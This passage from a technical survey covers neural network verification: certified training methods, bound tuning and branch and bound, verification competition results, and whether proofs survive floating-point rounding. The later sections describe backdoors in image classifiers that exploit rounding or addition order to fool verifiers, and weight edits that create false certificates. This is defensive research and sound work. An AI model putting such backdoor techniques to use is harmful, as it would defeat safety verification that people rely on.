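| DeepPoly | 3.36 | 70.2% | out of memory | no | high |

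IBP gave the best result in five of the six combinations of dataset and architecture. In the sixth, a fully connected network trained on pictures of clothing, CROWN-IBP reached 41.1% and IBP reached 40.4%.

The optimiser must be part of the explanation. The hybrid zonotope used here is strictly tighter than IBP, so it proves every property that IBP proves on the same network. Jovanović and colleagues point out that with a perfect optimiser, training with the hybrid zonotope could therefore never do worse than training with IBP. Gradient descent evidently finds poorer weights when it uses the tighter bounds.

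They propose two reasons. One is continuity, which DeepPoly lacks because its bounds can jump when a relaxation slope switches. Take a single neuron max(0, x + w) + 1 with x in [−1, 1]. DeepPoly's lower bound is 1 for −1 ≤ w ≤ 0 and w for 0 < w ≤ 1. At w = 0.1 the bound is only 0.1, and the gradient points towards larger w, even though reducing w to 0 would raise the bound to 1. The hybrid zonotope's bounds can also jump when l, the lower bound on a ReLU's input, reaches 0, because an exact expression then replaces the interval for the ReLU.

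The other is sensitivity, or how complicated the output bound becomes as the first-layer weights move along the gradient. An interval bound is piecewise linear. In DeepZ and DeepPoly, each slope u/(u − l) is a ratio of quantities that depend on the weights, and later layers combine many such ratios, so the bound is a ratio of polynomials. With three affine layers of M neurons each and ReLUs between them, the degree can reach 6M², or 60,000 for M = 100. Such functions can have many poor local optima where gradient descent gets stuck. The degree is a worst-case figure and doesn't measure how rough a typical loss is.

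The table cannot separate these causes, because IBP is the only method that is both continuous and insensitive. Jovanović and colleagues ran a more direct experiment by changing IBP itself. When they widened every interval before each ReLU, certified robustness on MNIST fell from 85.4% with an extra width of 0.01 to 80.0% with an extra width of 1, so looseness does hurt when nothing else changes. They then let the extra width jump between 0 and 1 as the bounds moved, which makes the intervals discontinuous but tighter on average than a constant extra width of 1. Certified robustness was 81.8% with few jumps and 57.0% with a thousand times as many, so frequent jumps can outweigh a gain in tightness. They also tried to repair the tighter domains, but none of the repaired versions outperformed IBP. Making DeepPoly continuous, for example, also made it looser.

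Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, kept the bounds and smoothed the loss, replacing its value at the current weights with its average over nearby weights drawn from a normal distribution. They proved that this average is continuous and differentiable. Smoothing raised the certified accuracy of DeepPoly training from 90.0% to 91.9% and that of CROWN-IBP from 88.8% to 90.7%, while IBP's fell from 91.2% to 90.5%. With smoothing, DeepPoly, which has the tightest bounds of the three, gave the highest certified accuracy, as one would expect if the shape of the loss had been the obstacle. But its lead over unsmoothed IBP was only 0.7 points, and each training step requires computing the loss at several sets of weights. The amount of smoothing also matters. On one small network, a standard deviation of 0.000001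 left a false minimum in place, 0.00005 removed it, and 0.0005 flattened the loss almost completely.

A third explanation is regularisation, meaning that the loss restricts which functions the network can learn. Jovanović and colleagues cite an earlier conjecture that tight bounds restrict networks too much, whereas Balauca and colleagues attribute severe regularisation to intervals. The gradient example supports the second view, as does an experiment in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026). Reducing the weight of the interval loss on TinyImageNet raised standard accuracy, while certified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. Intervals therefore seem to over-regularise, which explains why they lower accuracy but not why tighter bounds did worse.

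How the table measures tightness may explain part of the paradox. Melis and colleagues cite a finding by Mao and colleagues that IBP training makes interval bounds fit the network more closely, while training with other bounds does not. Intervals that are very loose on an ordinary network can therefore be fairly tight on one trained with them.

The retuned results also show that the paradox does not hold in every setting. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues reached 60.9% certified accuracy with CROWN-IBP and 56.0% with IBP, and CROWN-IBP's standard accuracy was also seven points higher. At this radius, CROWN-IBP did best when training kept a substantial share of the tighter bounds to the end. At 8/255, CROWN-IBP needed to switch almost entirely to interval bounds, and IBP still did slightly better.

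### Mixed losses and current accuracies

Recent methods combine interval bounds with adversarial training. MTL-IBP adds the two losses with weights α and 1 − α. SABR runs IBP on a smaller box around an input found by an attack. In the example network, an attack would find the input (1, 0). A box a quarter as wide as the full square, centered on that input and then shifted just far enough to fit inside the square, has x₁ in [0.5, 1] and x₂ in [−0.25, 0.25]. Intervals give y ≤ 2.5 on this box, which is much closer to the true maximum of 2 than the bound of 4 for the whole square.

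Such a loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst case. The final proofs are still valid because a sound verifier checks the full region after training.

Two newer methods add a teacher, an adversarially trained network with the same architecture as the student. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduces CC-Dist, which trains the student to bring its activations before the last layer closer to the teacher's. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, instead trains the student to match its label probabilities on attacked images to the teacher's on clean ones, and adds the ordinary IBP loss.

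The table gives standard and certified accuracy in percent. Kaulen and colleagues list two configurations for each of the four retuned methods, and the table uses the one with the higher certified accuracy. ImageNet64 is ImageNet with its images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | ImageNet64, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, retuned | 69.2 / 56.0 | 51.0 / 35.4 | 32.1 / 21.6 | – |
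| CROWN-IBP, retuned | 76.3 / 60.9 | 52.5 / 34.4 | 30.8 / 22.2 | – |
| SABR, retuned | 80.2 / 64.4 | 54.9 / 35.0 | 40.6 / 28.9 | – |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.9 / 64.5 | 54.2 / 35.3 | 39.8 / 30.7 | – |
| CC-Dist | 81.6 / 64.4 | 55.2 / 35.1 | 43.9 / 27.6 | 28.6 / 14.1 |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 | – |

Many of these differences are too small to rank the methods. Kaulen and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 0.5 points between training runs, and they treat smaller differences as insignificant. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AD-CERT is less than half a point ahead of retuned IBP in certified accuracy. SortNet, which doesn't use ReLUs, reaches 40.4% in the same setting, so the limit on certified accuracy may come from ReLU networks or from how researchers train them. At the smaller radii, the mixed losses are clearly better than plain IBP.

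Tuning can matter more than the choice of method. On TinyImageNet, retuned MTL-IBP certifies 2.5 points more than AD-CERT, which Melis and colleagues describe as the state of the art. In their controlled comparison on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT beat CC-Dist by 5.4 points, but their CC-Dist network certified only 59.8% of images, whereas De Palma reports 64.4% for the same method.

The retuned figures are also somewhat optimistic because Kaulen and colleagues followed common practice and chose settings by their results on the test images. When they chose settings for CIFAR-10 using separate validation images, the trade-offs between the two accuracies were almost always worse.

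### The cost in accuracy and the ease of certification

De Palma compared CC-Dist students with their teachers, which shows the drawbacks and benefits of certified training. "Under attack" is the percentage of images still classified correctly after AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. The certified figures cover only the first 500 test images, so they differ from those in the previous table and can exceed the "under attack" figures.

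| Test | Teacher: standard | Under attack | Certified | Student: standard | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.2 | 73.3 | 1.2 | 81.6 | 70.7 | 64.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.2 | 41.6 | 0.0 | 55.1 | 36.8 | 35.8 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.2 | 34.2 | 17.4 | 43.8 | 32.3 | 32.6 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 40.3 | 25.3 | 0.0 | 28.2 | 17.9 | 5.6 |

The students lose between 3 and 23 points of standard accuracy. They are also weaker under attack, and *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) studies this problem. The teachers may well be robust on many more images than the students, but the verifier can prove it for very few of those images. A user who needs proofs has to accept a network that makes more mistakes. The graph networks lost far less accuracy, perhaps because tolerating 12 flips among hundreds or thousands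 of features per node is easier than tolerating a change to every pixel.

Certified training makes proofs easier because it minimises the quantity the verifier later computes. It also leaves fewer ReLUs unstable. Jovanović and colleagues observed that ReLUs became stable during training with the hybrid zonotope, but more stayed unstable during training with DeepPoly.

Training with a heavier interval loss leaves less work for the verifier. Kaulen and colleagues retrained published CIFAR-10 configurations at 2/255 and certified them with CROWN alone. For the IBP network, CROWN proved 53.2% of images robust and attacks failed on 57.5%, so about 4% remained undecided. For MTL-IBP, the figures were 50.1% and 68.8%, leaving almost 19% undecided. Much of MTL-IBP's advantage therefore appears only after branch and bound, which raised certified accuracy from 51.4% to 63.2% in the original MTL-IBP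 paper. Verifying the selected MTL-IBP networks this way at 2/255 took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds reduced the total to 208 hours and left the best trade-offs unchanged.

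## Tuning the bounds, splitting the input, and the verification competitions

Certified training uses gradients to change the weights. A verifier must keep the weights fixed, but it can use the same kind of gradient to adjust the relaxation slopes and tighten its bounds. Any slope between 0 and 1 is sound, so the verifier can search that range for the best ones.

In the running example, let a₁ and a₂ be the slopes of the lower lines for r₁ and r₂. Backsubstitution gives

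y ≥ a₁(x₁ + x₂) + a₂(x₁ − x₂) = (a₁ + a₂)x₁ + (a₁ − a₂)x₂,

and the smallest value of the right-hand side on the square is −|a₁ + a₂| − |a₁ − a₂|. Slopes (1, 1) give −2, (0.5, 0.5) give −1, and (0, 0) give 0, the true minimum.

A gradient search finds these last slopes. The bound equals −2 times the larger slope, so each step lowers only that slope. Starting from (0.8, 0.6) with a step size of 0.2, the slopes become (0.4, 0.6), (0.4, 0.2) and (0, 0.2), while the bound rises from −1.6 to −1.2, −0.8 and −0.4. The next step would lower the second slope to −0.2, which is not allowed, so the verifier sets it to 0 and the bound reaches 0. Every bound in the search is sound, so it can stop at any time.

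DeepPoly's rule already gives (0, 0) here, but allowing only slopes of 0 or 1 can make the bound loose. Suppose the network has a shortcut from x₁ and computes d = y − x₁. The lower bound is then −|a₁ + a₂ − 1| − |a₁ − a₂|. All four combinations of 0 and 1 give −1, while (0.5, 0.5) gives 0, which is again the true minimum. The best slopes differ between y and d, so the tightest bounds require tuning the slopes separately for each property.

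*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced this method, now known as α-CROWN. If the bounds l and u on the hidden neurons stay fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as a linear program that uses both lower lines for every ReLU. But the slopes in early layers also affect l and u in later ones, so α-CROWN can tighten those too. A linear program has to keep l and u fixed, because the upper line contains the product of h and u/(u − l), which is not linear if l and u vary along with h. In an example that the paper plots over 200 steps, the tuned bound soon becomes tighter than the bound from a linear program that uses untuned hidden bounds.

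Tuning cannot improve the upper bound y ≤ 3, which uses only the upper lines, so proving y ≤ 2.5 still requires splitting the problem.

### Splitting ReLUs or inputs

One way to split is by the sign of a ReLU's input, which makes that ReLU stable on both sides:

- If h₁ < 0, then r₁ = 0 and y ≤ ½x₁ − ½x₂ + 1 ≤ 2.
- If h₁ ≥ 0, then r₁ = h₁ and y ≤ 1½x₁ + ½x₂ + 1 ≤ 3, which is not enough. Splitting again on h₂ gives y = 2x₁ ≤ 2 on one side and y = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 on the other.

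Three subproblems therefore prove y ≤ 2, which no choice of slopes could do on the whole square.

The other way is to cut the input region into smaller boxes. Halving the ranges of both x₁ and x₂ gives four squares. Backsubstitution proves y ≤ 2.5 on the two with x₁ ≥ 0 and y ≤ 1 on the two with x₁ ≤ 0. Input splitting works well with few inputs, but halving every input's range once gives 64 boxes for six inputs and 2³⁰⁷² for a CIFAR-10 image. Verifiers therefore usually split ReLUs in image classifiers and inputs in small control networks.

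Splitting ReLUs, unlike splitting inputs, can create subproblems that no input satisfies. Suppose the example had a third neuron h₃ = x₁ with r₃ = max(0, h₃), and the verifier had to prove r₃ ≤ r₁ + r₂. The property is true, but one subproblem has h₁ < 0, h₂ < 0 and h₃ ≥ 0, which is impossible because the first two conditions imply x₁ < 0. Ordinary bound propagation sets r₁ and r₂ to 0 and r₃ to x₁, but it doesn't use the conditions when bounding x₁, so it returns r₃ − r₁ − r₂ ≤ 1. This bound is too loose to prove the property, and no ReLU is left to split.

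Xu and colleagues prove that branch and bound with bound propagation alone is incomplete for this reason. Their program calls a linear-programming solver, which keeps the conditions, only when bound propagation stops making progress.

A later method, β-CROWN, includes the conditions in the bounds. In this subproblem −h₁ and −h₂ are both positive, so adding any positive multiple of them to an upper bound is sound. Adding half of each gives

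x₁ − ½(x₁ + x₂) − ½(x₁ − x₂) = 0,

which proves the property there. The multipliers are the β in the method's name, and gradients can tune them in the same way as the slopes.

### Bounding subproblems in batches

Most earlier verifiers solved a linear program for each subproblem in turn on a CPU. Xu and colleagues instead kept a list of undecided subproblems, took up to 400 at a time, split each in two and bounded all the halves together on a GPU. They discarded the halves they proved and returned the rest to the list. They switched to the linear-programming solver only when the list reached 12,000 subproblems.

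They compared this with BaBSR, a verifier that uses linear programs, on three CIFAR-10 networks with a one-hour limit per property. Both choose which ReLU to split by essentially the same rule, so the comparison mainly concerns how they compute bounds. Times and subproblem counts are averages.

| Test | BaBSR: time | Subproblems | Timed out | GPU batches: time | Subproblems | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
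| Base network, easy | 523 s | 585 | 0% | 12 s | 2,589 | 0% |
| Base network, hard | 2,875 s | 1,843 | 35.2% | 634 s | 96,755 | 13.0% |
| Wide network | 3,325 s | 455 | 50.3% | 375 s | 53,481 | 8.5% |
| Deep network | 2,855 s | 365 | 54.0% | 82 s | 1,439 | 1.6% |

The first row gives the clearest comparison because neither program timed out. The GPU program needed more than four times as many subproblems but processed them almost 200 times as fast, so it finished 44 times faster. Methods other than bound propagation could also benefit from batching. Another GPU verifier, based on Lagrangian decomposition, took 16 seconds on the easy properties and 628 on the hard ones, though it was almost three times slower on the deep network.

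The verifier α,β-CROWN combines slope tuning, β-CROWN and batched splitting. Later versions add cutting planes, extra linear constraints that exclude points the relaxation allows but the network cannot produce. For smaller networks, it can also call a mixed-integer solver, which handles the on/off choice of each ReLU exactly. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the developers also describe Clip-and-Verify, a step that discards parts of a subproblem that are already proved. They report that it more than halved the running time on some control problems.

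### Scepter's input-splitting study

Input splitting analyses the same network on many different boxes, so it suits Scepter, which prepares its code once per architecture. Singh and colleagues ran the same splitting procedure with DeepPoly bounds from either Scepter or auto_LiRPA on two sets of control problems from the verification competition. The first, lsnc_relu, has 80 properties about the stability of a neural network that steers a quadrotor drone. The second, Cersyve, involves checking safety certificates for nine control systems.

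| | lsnc_relu | Cersyve |
|---|---|---|
| Properties | 80 | 36 |
| Time limit per property | 25 s | 100 s |
| Solved with Scepter | 80 | 33 |
| Solved with auto_LiRPA | 12 | 32 |
| Scepter's speedup where both succeeded | 5.94 | 3.37 |

Scepter finished every lsnc_relu property within 19 seconds, processing a median of 6.27 million boxes per second. In the 2026 competition, the two best tools found counterexamples for 12 of these 80 properties and proved the other 68. auto_LiRPA therefore almost certainly solved only the 12 false properties and proved none of the true ones.

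The results on the two benchmarks probably differ because the difficulty of the problems is distributed differently. On lsnc_relu, Scepter processed boxes 5.42 times as fast as auto_LiRPA. The 68 properties that auto_LiRPA left unsolved all needed more work than it could do in 25 seconds, but no more than Scepter could. This is plausible because the properties are randomly chosen regions for one controller and so tend to be similarly hard. If the speed ratio held for these 68, auto_LiRPA would have needed at most about 103 seconds for each, so a two-minute limit might have produced a tie.

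The Cersyve problems come from different control systems with two to six state variables. Both programs solved most of them, neither solved three, and only the faster program solved the remaining one. A speedup of 3.37 is less than the factor of 4 needed for two more halvings along a single input, so it rarely helps with a problem that the slower program is far from solving.

The time limits are close to the competition's, so Singh and colleagues did not choose them to favor Scepter. But auto_LiRPA with plain DeepPoly bounds is a weak baseline on lsnc_relu. α,β-CROWN, with all its additional techniques, solved the same 80 properties in the 2026 competition, where the average limit was about 27 seconds.

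### How the competition equalises hardware

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The organisers run every tool themselves on rented Amazon machines of equal cost. Each team picks one of three:

- a 64-core machine without a GPU
- an 8-core machine with a 16 GB V100 GPU
- a 32-core machine with a 24 GB A10G GPU

Teams have to fix their tools' settings before they see the final problems, as Brix, Bak and colleagues explain in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024).

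A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100, and the others get a proportional score. Speed earns no bonus. The organisers also measure each tool's start-up time on tiny networks and adjust the time limits to account for it, which removes the kind of advantage that Luna had over auto_LiRPA.

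The regular track had 16 benchmarks in 2025 and 24 in 2026. The table gives total scores as a percentage of the maximum. The 2025 figures use the stricter of two rules for checking counterexamples.

| Tool | Machine, 2025 | Score, 2025 | Machine, 2026 | Score, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | GPU | 97.9% | GPU | 97.7% |
| Vibecheck | – | – | GPU | 94.9% |
| PyRAT | CPU | 76.8% | GPU | 75.6% |
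| NeuralSAT | GPU | 89.4% | GPU | 71.9% |
| NNV | GPU | 49.8% | GPU | 47.9% |
| CORA | GPU | 61.7% | GPU | 44.0% |
| nnenum | CPU | 46.3% | CPU | 20.4% |

Both years' reports conclude that the best tools use bound propagation on GPUs with branch and bound. Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, takes this approach, combining polyhedral bounds, zonotopes and tuned slopes with a GPU search. Its developers wrote it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code.

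PyRAT is the strongest self-described abstract interpreter among the entrants, and it relies mainly on zonotopes. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* reports that the tool placed second in 2024, and it came third in both 2025 and 2026. It splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks. In 2026 it solved all 186 aircraft collision avoidance problems, as did α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck. It was weaker on large image classifiers, where it completed 75 proofs on TinyImageNet and α,β-CROWN completed 139. It also proved none of the 68 true lsnc_relu properties.

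### Unsolved problems

Ladner and colleagues list 3,373 problems in the regular track for 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164, leaving 209 (6.2%) unsolved. Vibecheck left 7.9% unsolved and PyRAT 20.6%. These rates look low partly because one benchmark of small sentence classifiers contributes 1,080 problems, all of which the top two tools solved. Without that benchmark, the winner's unsolved rate rises to 9.1%.

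Of the winner's 209 unsolved problems, 190 come from five image-classification benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Problems | Unsolved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | 200 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 40 |
| CORA | 180 | 28 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 23 |
| Challenging certified training | 60 | 22 |

These rates depend strongly on which problems the benchmark designers chose. For the last benchmark, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of six networks with a limit of 1,000 seconds, and only 5% timed out. He then chose 60 problems, 18 of them from those timeouts, so the 37% left unsolved in the competition is weak evidence of how often verification would fail on an ordinary test image. The designers of the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and vision-transformer benchmarks also removed problems that plain CROWN-style bounds could prove.

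The vision transformer results may also overstate what the tools can prove. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly every problem with a known counterexample, and Ladner and colleagues warn that it may fail to expose unsound tools. A tool called ACT received credit for proving all 200 problems, the same score as a program that always answered "proved" would have got, although ACT came tenth overall and incurred penalties for wrong answers on other benchmarks.

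### What the scores say about GPUs

PyRAT's results best show why the ranking shouldn't be treated as a test of hardware. In 2025 it came third on the machine without a GPU, ahead of CORA and NNV on GPU machines. It moved to a GPU machine in 2026 and came third again, with almost the same share of the points. The benchmarks and opponents had changed, so the two results can't be used to isolate the GPU's contribution. A tool entered on a GPU machine may also run some of its analysis on the CPU. NNV ran on a GPU machine in both years, but only its probabilistic method uses the GPU, and its reachability analysis runs on the CPU.

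A tool that solves a problem in one second gets the same points as one that takes 100 seconds, so a GPU improves the score only if it brings a problem under the time limit, as Scepter did for the 68 lsnc_relu proofs.

Penalties for wrong answers can outweigh such gains. NeuralSAT solved 89% of the sentence-classification problems in 2026, but 86 penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples cut its score on that benchmark to zero. If it had returned "unknown" in those 86 cases, it would have gained 89.2 points and finished about one point ahead of PyRAT.

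Many points also come from attacks instead of bounds. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 problems, 1,182 of them by finding counterexamples. On the aerospace benchmark, which has the most inputs, four tools solved every problem this way. Success there shows that a tool can run and attack a network with that many inputs, but not that it can compute useful bounds for one.

Comparing SuperSimple with α,β-CROWN gives a rough idea of how much splitting adds. SuperSimple computes its bounds with CROWN and α-CROWN but never splits a problem. It proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. Splitting doesn't explain the whole difference, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU. On a malware-classification benchmark, SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 problems, one fewer than the winner. It proved nothing on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, as expected, because the designers had removed the problems that CROWN could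 prove.

Results from different tests can seem to conflict even for a single network. α,β-CROWN ran out of time on VGG-16 in Singh and colleagues' tests, but in the competition it proved all 18 VGG-16 properties on a smaller GPU, and PyRAT proved 15. The competition's time limit was slightly longer, at 20 minutes on average, and in some of its problems far fewer pixels could change.

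## Tests of whether GPU proofs survive floating-point rounding

The bounds so far apply to a network that computes with real numbers. A deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits, and it rounds after almost every operation. In single precision, a common format for running networks, a number has 24 significant binary digits. Whole numbers up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, are exact, but the next representable number is 16,777,218.

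As a result, the order of addition can change a sum. Suppose a computer adds 1, 1 and 2²⁴, which is 16,777,216. If it adds the two 1s first, it gets 2, and adding 2²⁴ gives the exact sum, 16,777,218. If it starts with 2²⁴ and adds a 1, it gets 16,777,217, which it rounds back to 16,777,216. The same rounding happens when it adds the second 1, so the total is 16,777,216.

The same loss can occur in the example network. Suppose a developer adds 2²⁴ to y in one layer and subtracts it in the next, which changes nothing in real arithmetic. At the input (1, 0), r₁ and r₂ are both 1. The program returns the correct y = 2 if it adds r₁ and r₂ first, but y = 0 if it starts with 2²⁴ and adds them one at a time. A verifier can correctly prove y ≥ 1.8 for real numbers in a small box around (1, 0), while the deployed program returns 0 at the centre of that box.

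A GPU splits long sums among threads and combines the partial sums in whatever order is fastest, which can change how the result is rounded. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check results from machines that round differently, also attributes varying results to merged operations and changes in scheduling. Rounding affects the network's calculation as well as the verifier's, so a verifier with exact arithmetic can still prove something false about the deployed network.

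### Attacks on verifiers

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses a mixed-integer solver. They darkened test images until MIPVerify could only just prove them robust. For each image, they took the input with the smallest margin in the permitted region and made tiny random changes to it until rounding pushed the margin below zero.

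"Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error" describes an attack on 32 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, run on five PyTorch implementations of convolution. In 82 of the 320 cases, the attack found a misclassified input that MIPVerify had ruled out. Of these, 32 came from the Winograd algorithm on a GPU, which is faster but makes larger rounding errors, and eight came from ordinary matrix multiplication on a GPU. The same proof can therefore hold on one implementation and fail on another.

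Getting a wrong result from CROWN was harder. It proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds were too loose for such narrow margins. Jia and Rinard then designed a network to produce a wrong result from CROWN. One of the network's neurons stays off in real arithmetic by the smallest possible amount, but rounding switches it on. The design worked on all five implementations.

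In 2021, Zombori and colleagues hid a backdoor in a network by exploiting numerical errors in the verifier's solver. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes backdoors that respond to the deployed program's arithmetic instead. In one of them, a neuron computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Other neurons detect the order of addition. When a backdoor is active, the network shifts every label by one, and its accuracy falls from 98.11% to 0.11%. On one GPU, a backdoored network failed when it classified images one at a time but worked normally on batches of ten.

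Szász and colleagues tested ten verifier set-ups, including α,β-CROWN, DeepPoly and DeepZ:

| Backdoor | Set-ups fooled |
|---|---|
| Precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy to detect | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 10 of 10 |
| Zombori and colleagues' attack | 3 of the 8 that gave a result |

The hardest backdoor never became active in the eight environments tested, so that row describes a failure that is possible but was not observed. The backdoors also use enormous weights that an inspector would notice, although an attacker could spread these over several layers.

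### JET and the missing rounding controls

Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (2026), looked for false proofs without planting backdoors. They took nine problems from SAT-ReLU, a competition benchmark of networks with one hidden layer, and turned off the tools' separate searches for counterexamples. They compared four established verifiers with JET, their own GPU solver, which uses intervals with outward rounding and splits the input region. Each run had a five-minute limit.

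| Verifier | Device | Correct | False proofs | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | CPU | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN | GPU | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| NeuralSAT | CPU and GPU, each | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT | CPU | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT | GPU | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Marabou | CPU | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| JET | CPU and GPU, each | 2 | 0 | 7 |

All five false proofs concern the same two small problems, for which other tools found counterexamples. Tsao and Talbot attribute the errors to rounding, but the experiment doesn't rule out a programming bug. PyRAT's CPU version, which rounds safely, might have shown which was the cause, but it timed out on both problems. JET gave no wrong answers, but this is weak evidence of soundness because both its answers were counterexamples, not proofs.

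PyRAT's GPU version lacks safe rounding because it relies on PyTorch, which doesn't let a program choose the rounding direction. auto_LiRPA also runs on PyTorch, and Szász and colleagues report that it ignores numerical errors entirely. The theorem behind Scepter holds only in exact arithmetic, so it doesn't cover rounding errors either.

### GPUPoly's outward rounding

GPUPoly uses interval coefficients to guard against rounding errors. For example, a ReLU with l = −2 and u = 1 has an upper line with slope 1/3. The nearest double-precision number, about 0.33333333333333331, is slightly too small, so a line with that slope passes just below the ReLU's true value at h = 1. GPUPoly instead stores the interval from that number to the next one up, which contains 1/3.

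These intervals keep rounding errors in the analysis from invalidating the bounds on the real-number network. To also cover rounding in the deployed network, GPUPoly widens each product to the next representable number in both directions before adding it to a sum. Müller and colleagues intended this to cover every rounding mode and every order of addition. This scheme doubles GPUPoly's memory use and requires its own matrix code.

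When GPUPoly sums 1, 1 and 2²⁴ in single precision, its allowance is large enough. Adding the ones first gives a lower bound of 2²⁴, which is also the result of starting from 2²⁴ and adding each one in turn. But Szász and colleagues prove that a similar widening rule, used in ERAN's CPU analyses, cannot cover every order. Their counterexample, nine ones and 2²⁴, also works against GPUPoly's rule. Adding the ones first gives a lower bound of 2²⁴ + 6, but a program that starts from 2²⁴ returns 2²⁴ because rounding removes each one as it is added. The claim to cover any order is therefore too strong, although Szász and colleagues did not test GPUPoly itself.

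*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested this on five fully connected image classifiers. ERAN always runs GPUPoly in double precision, so its proofs apply to a network that also runs in double precision. Murray changed ERAN's input code to use GPUPoly's single-precision mode, which matches the precision these networks run in. The table gives certified accuracy in percent. EMNIST is a set of handwritten characters, with 62 classes in ByClass and 47 in Balanced.

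| Dataset | GPUPoly, double | GPUPoly, single | Murray's certifier, no rounding | Murray's certifier, single |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.09 | 90.46 | 95.40 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 49.43 | 0.02 | 79.54 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.26 | 0.02 | 35.95 | 27.52 |
| EMNIST ByClass | 74.46 | 0.00 | 75.37 | 75.01 |
| EMNIST Balanced | 54.54 | 0.00 | 71.25 | 70.06 |

In double precision, GPUPoly lost no proofs when it allowed for the network's rounding. In single precision, the widened intervals grew through the layers until they were useless on four of the five networks. Part of the loss comes from GPUPoly's own single-precision arithmetic. When Murray kept the analysis in double precision and widened only the products by the single-precision error, certified accuracy recovered to 52.13% on EMNIST ByClass but reached only 3.00% on CIFAR-10. Even this version underestimates the rounding.

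Murray's certifier accounts for rounding separately. It uses a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the margin between two scores can change as the input moves. If m is the margin that the deployed network computes at the original image, the proof succeeds when

m − Lε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0,

where E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at that image and E₂ bounds it anywhere in the region. The network's rounding then reduces the margin once, instead of widening every product in the analysis. The comparison between the two tools favours Murray's, because the networks were trained for Lipschitz certification. The drop within each tool is more informative.

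These allowances depend heavily on the number format. For a sum of 500 products, the error can reach about 0.003% of the sum of their absolute values in single precision, but about 28% in half precision, which has 11 significant binary digits. Neither tool certified anything in half precision.

### Machine-checked rules

A proof can also be false because the abstract transformer is wrong. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) presents ProveSound, which checks transformers written in ConstraintFlow, the language that Neuton compiles. ProveSound replaces the network with a symbolic one whose values and bounds are unknowns. It then uses a logic solver to search for values that fit the description of the inputs but violate the description of the outputs. For an unstable ReLU, the solver searches for numbers l ≤ h ≤ u, with l < 0 < u, for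 which max(0, h) lies above the upper line. No such numbers exist, so the upper line is sound in any network.

ProveSound checks a rule's mathematics separately from the code that implements it. It can prove that the line with slope 1/3 is sound, but the program may use 0.33333333333333331. Neuton's correctness proof does not account for rounding either.

General program verifiers can analyse a network's code, including its rounding, but they struggle even with small networks. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports one set of results in which the verifier ESBMC solved 162 of 912 problems and gave no wrong answers. CBMC, another verifier, solved 371 but gave 121 wrong answers.

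### Ordinary networks and hostile ones

For ordinary networks, rounding errors are usually tiny compared with the proved margins. Murray examined three networks using a certifier that has machine-checked code and computes in exact arithmetic, but assumes the network doesn't round. Murray then searched within the standard radius of every certified test image for another 8-bit image that the single-precision network classified differently, and found none. False certificates existed for specially constructed inputs, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002.

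Murray then altered the weights of the MNIST network, adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelling it in the output layer. This barely affected accuracy (98.33% instead of 98.40%). The certifier still certified 9,549 images, but the search now found counterexamples for 24 of them. Similar changes produced false certificates for 2.5% of the certified Fashion MNIST images and 7.9% of those from CIFAR-10. The certifier's own arithmetic was already exact, so making it more precise could not have prevented these errors.

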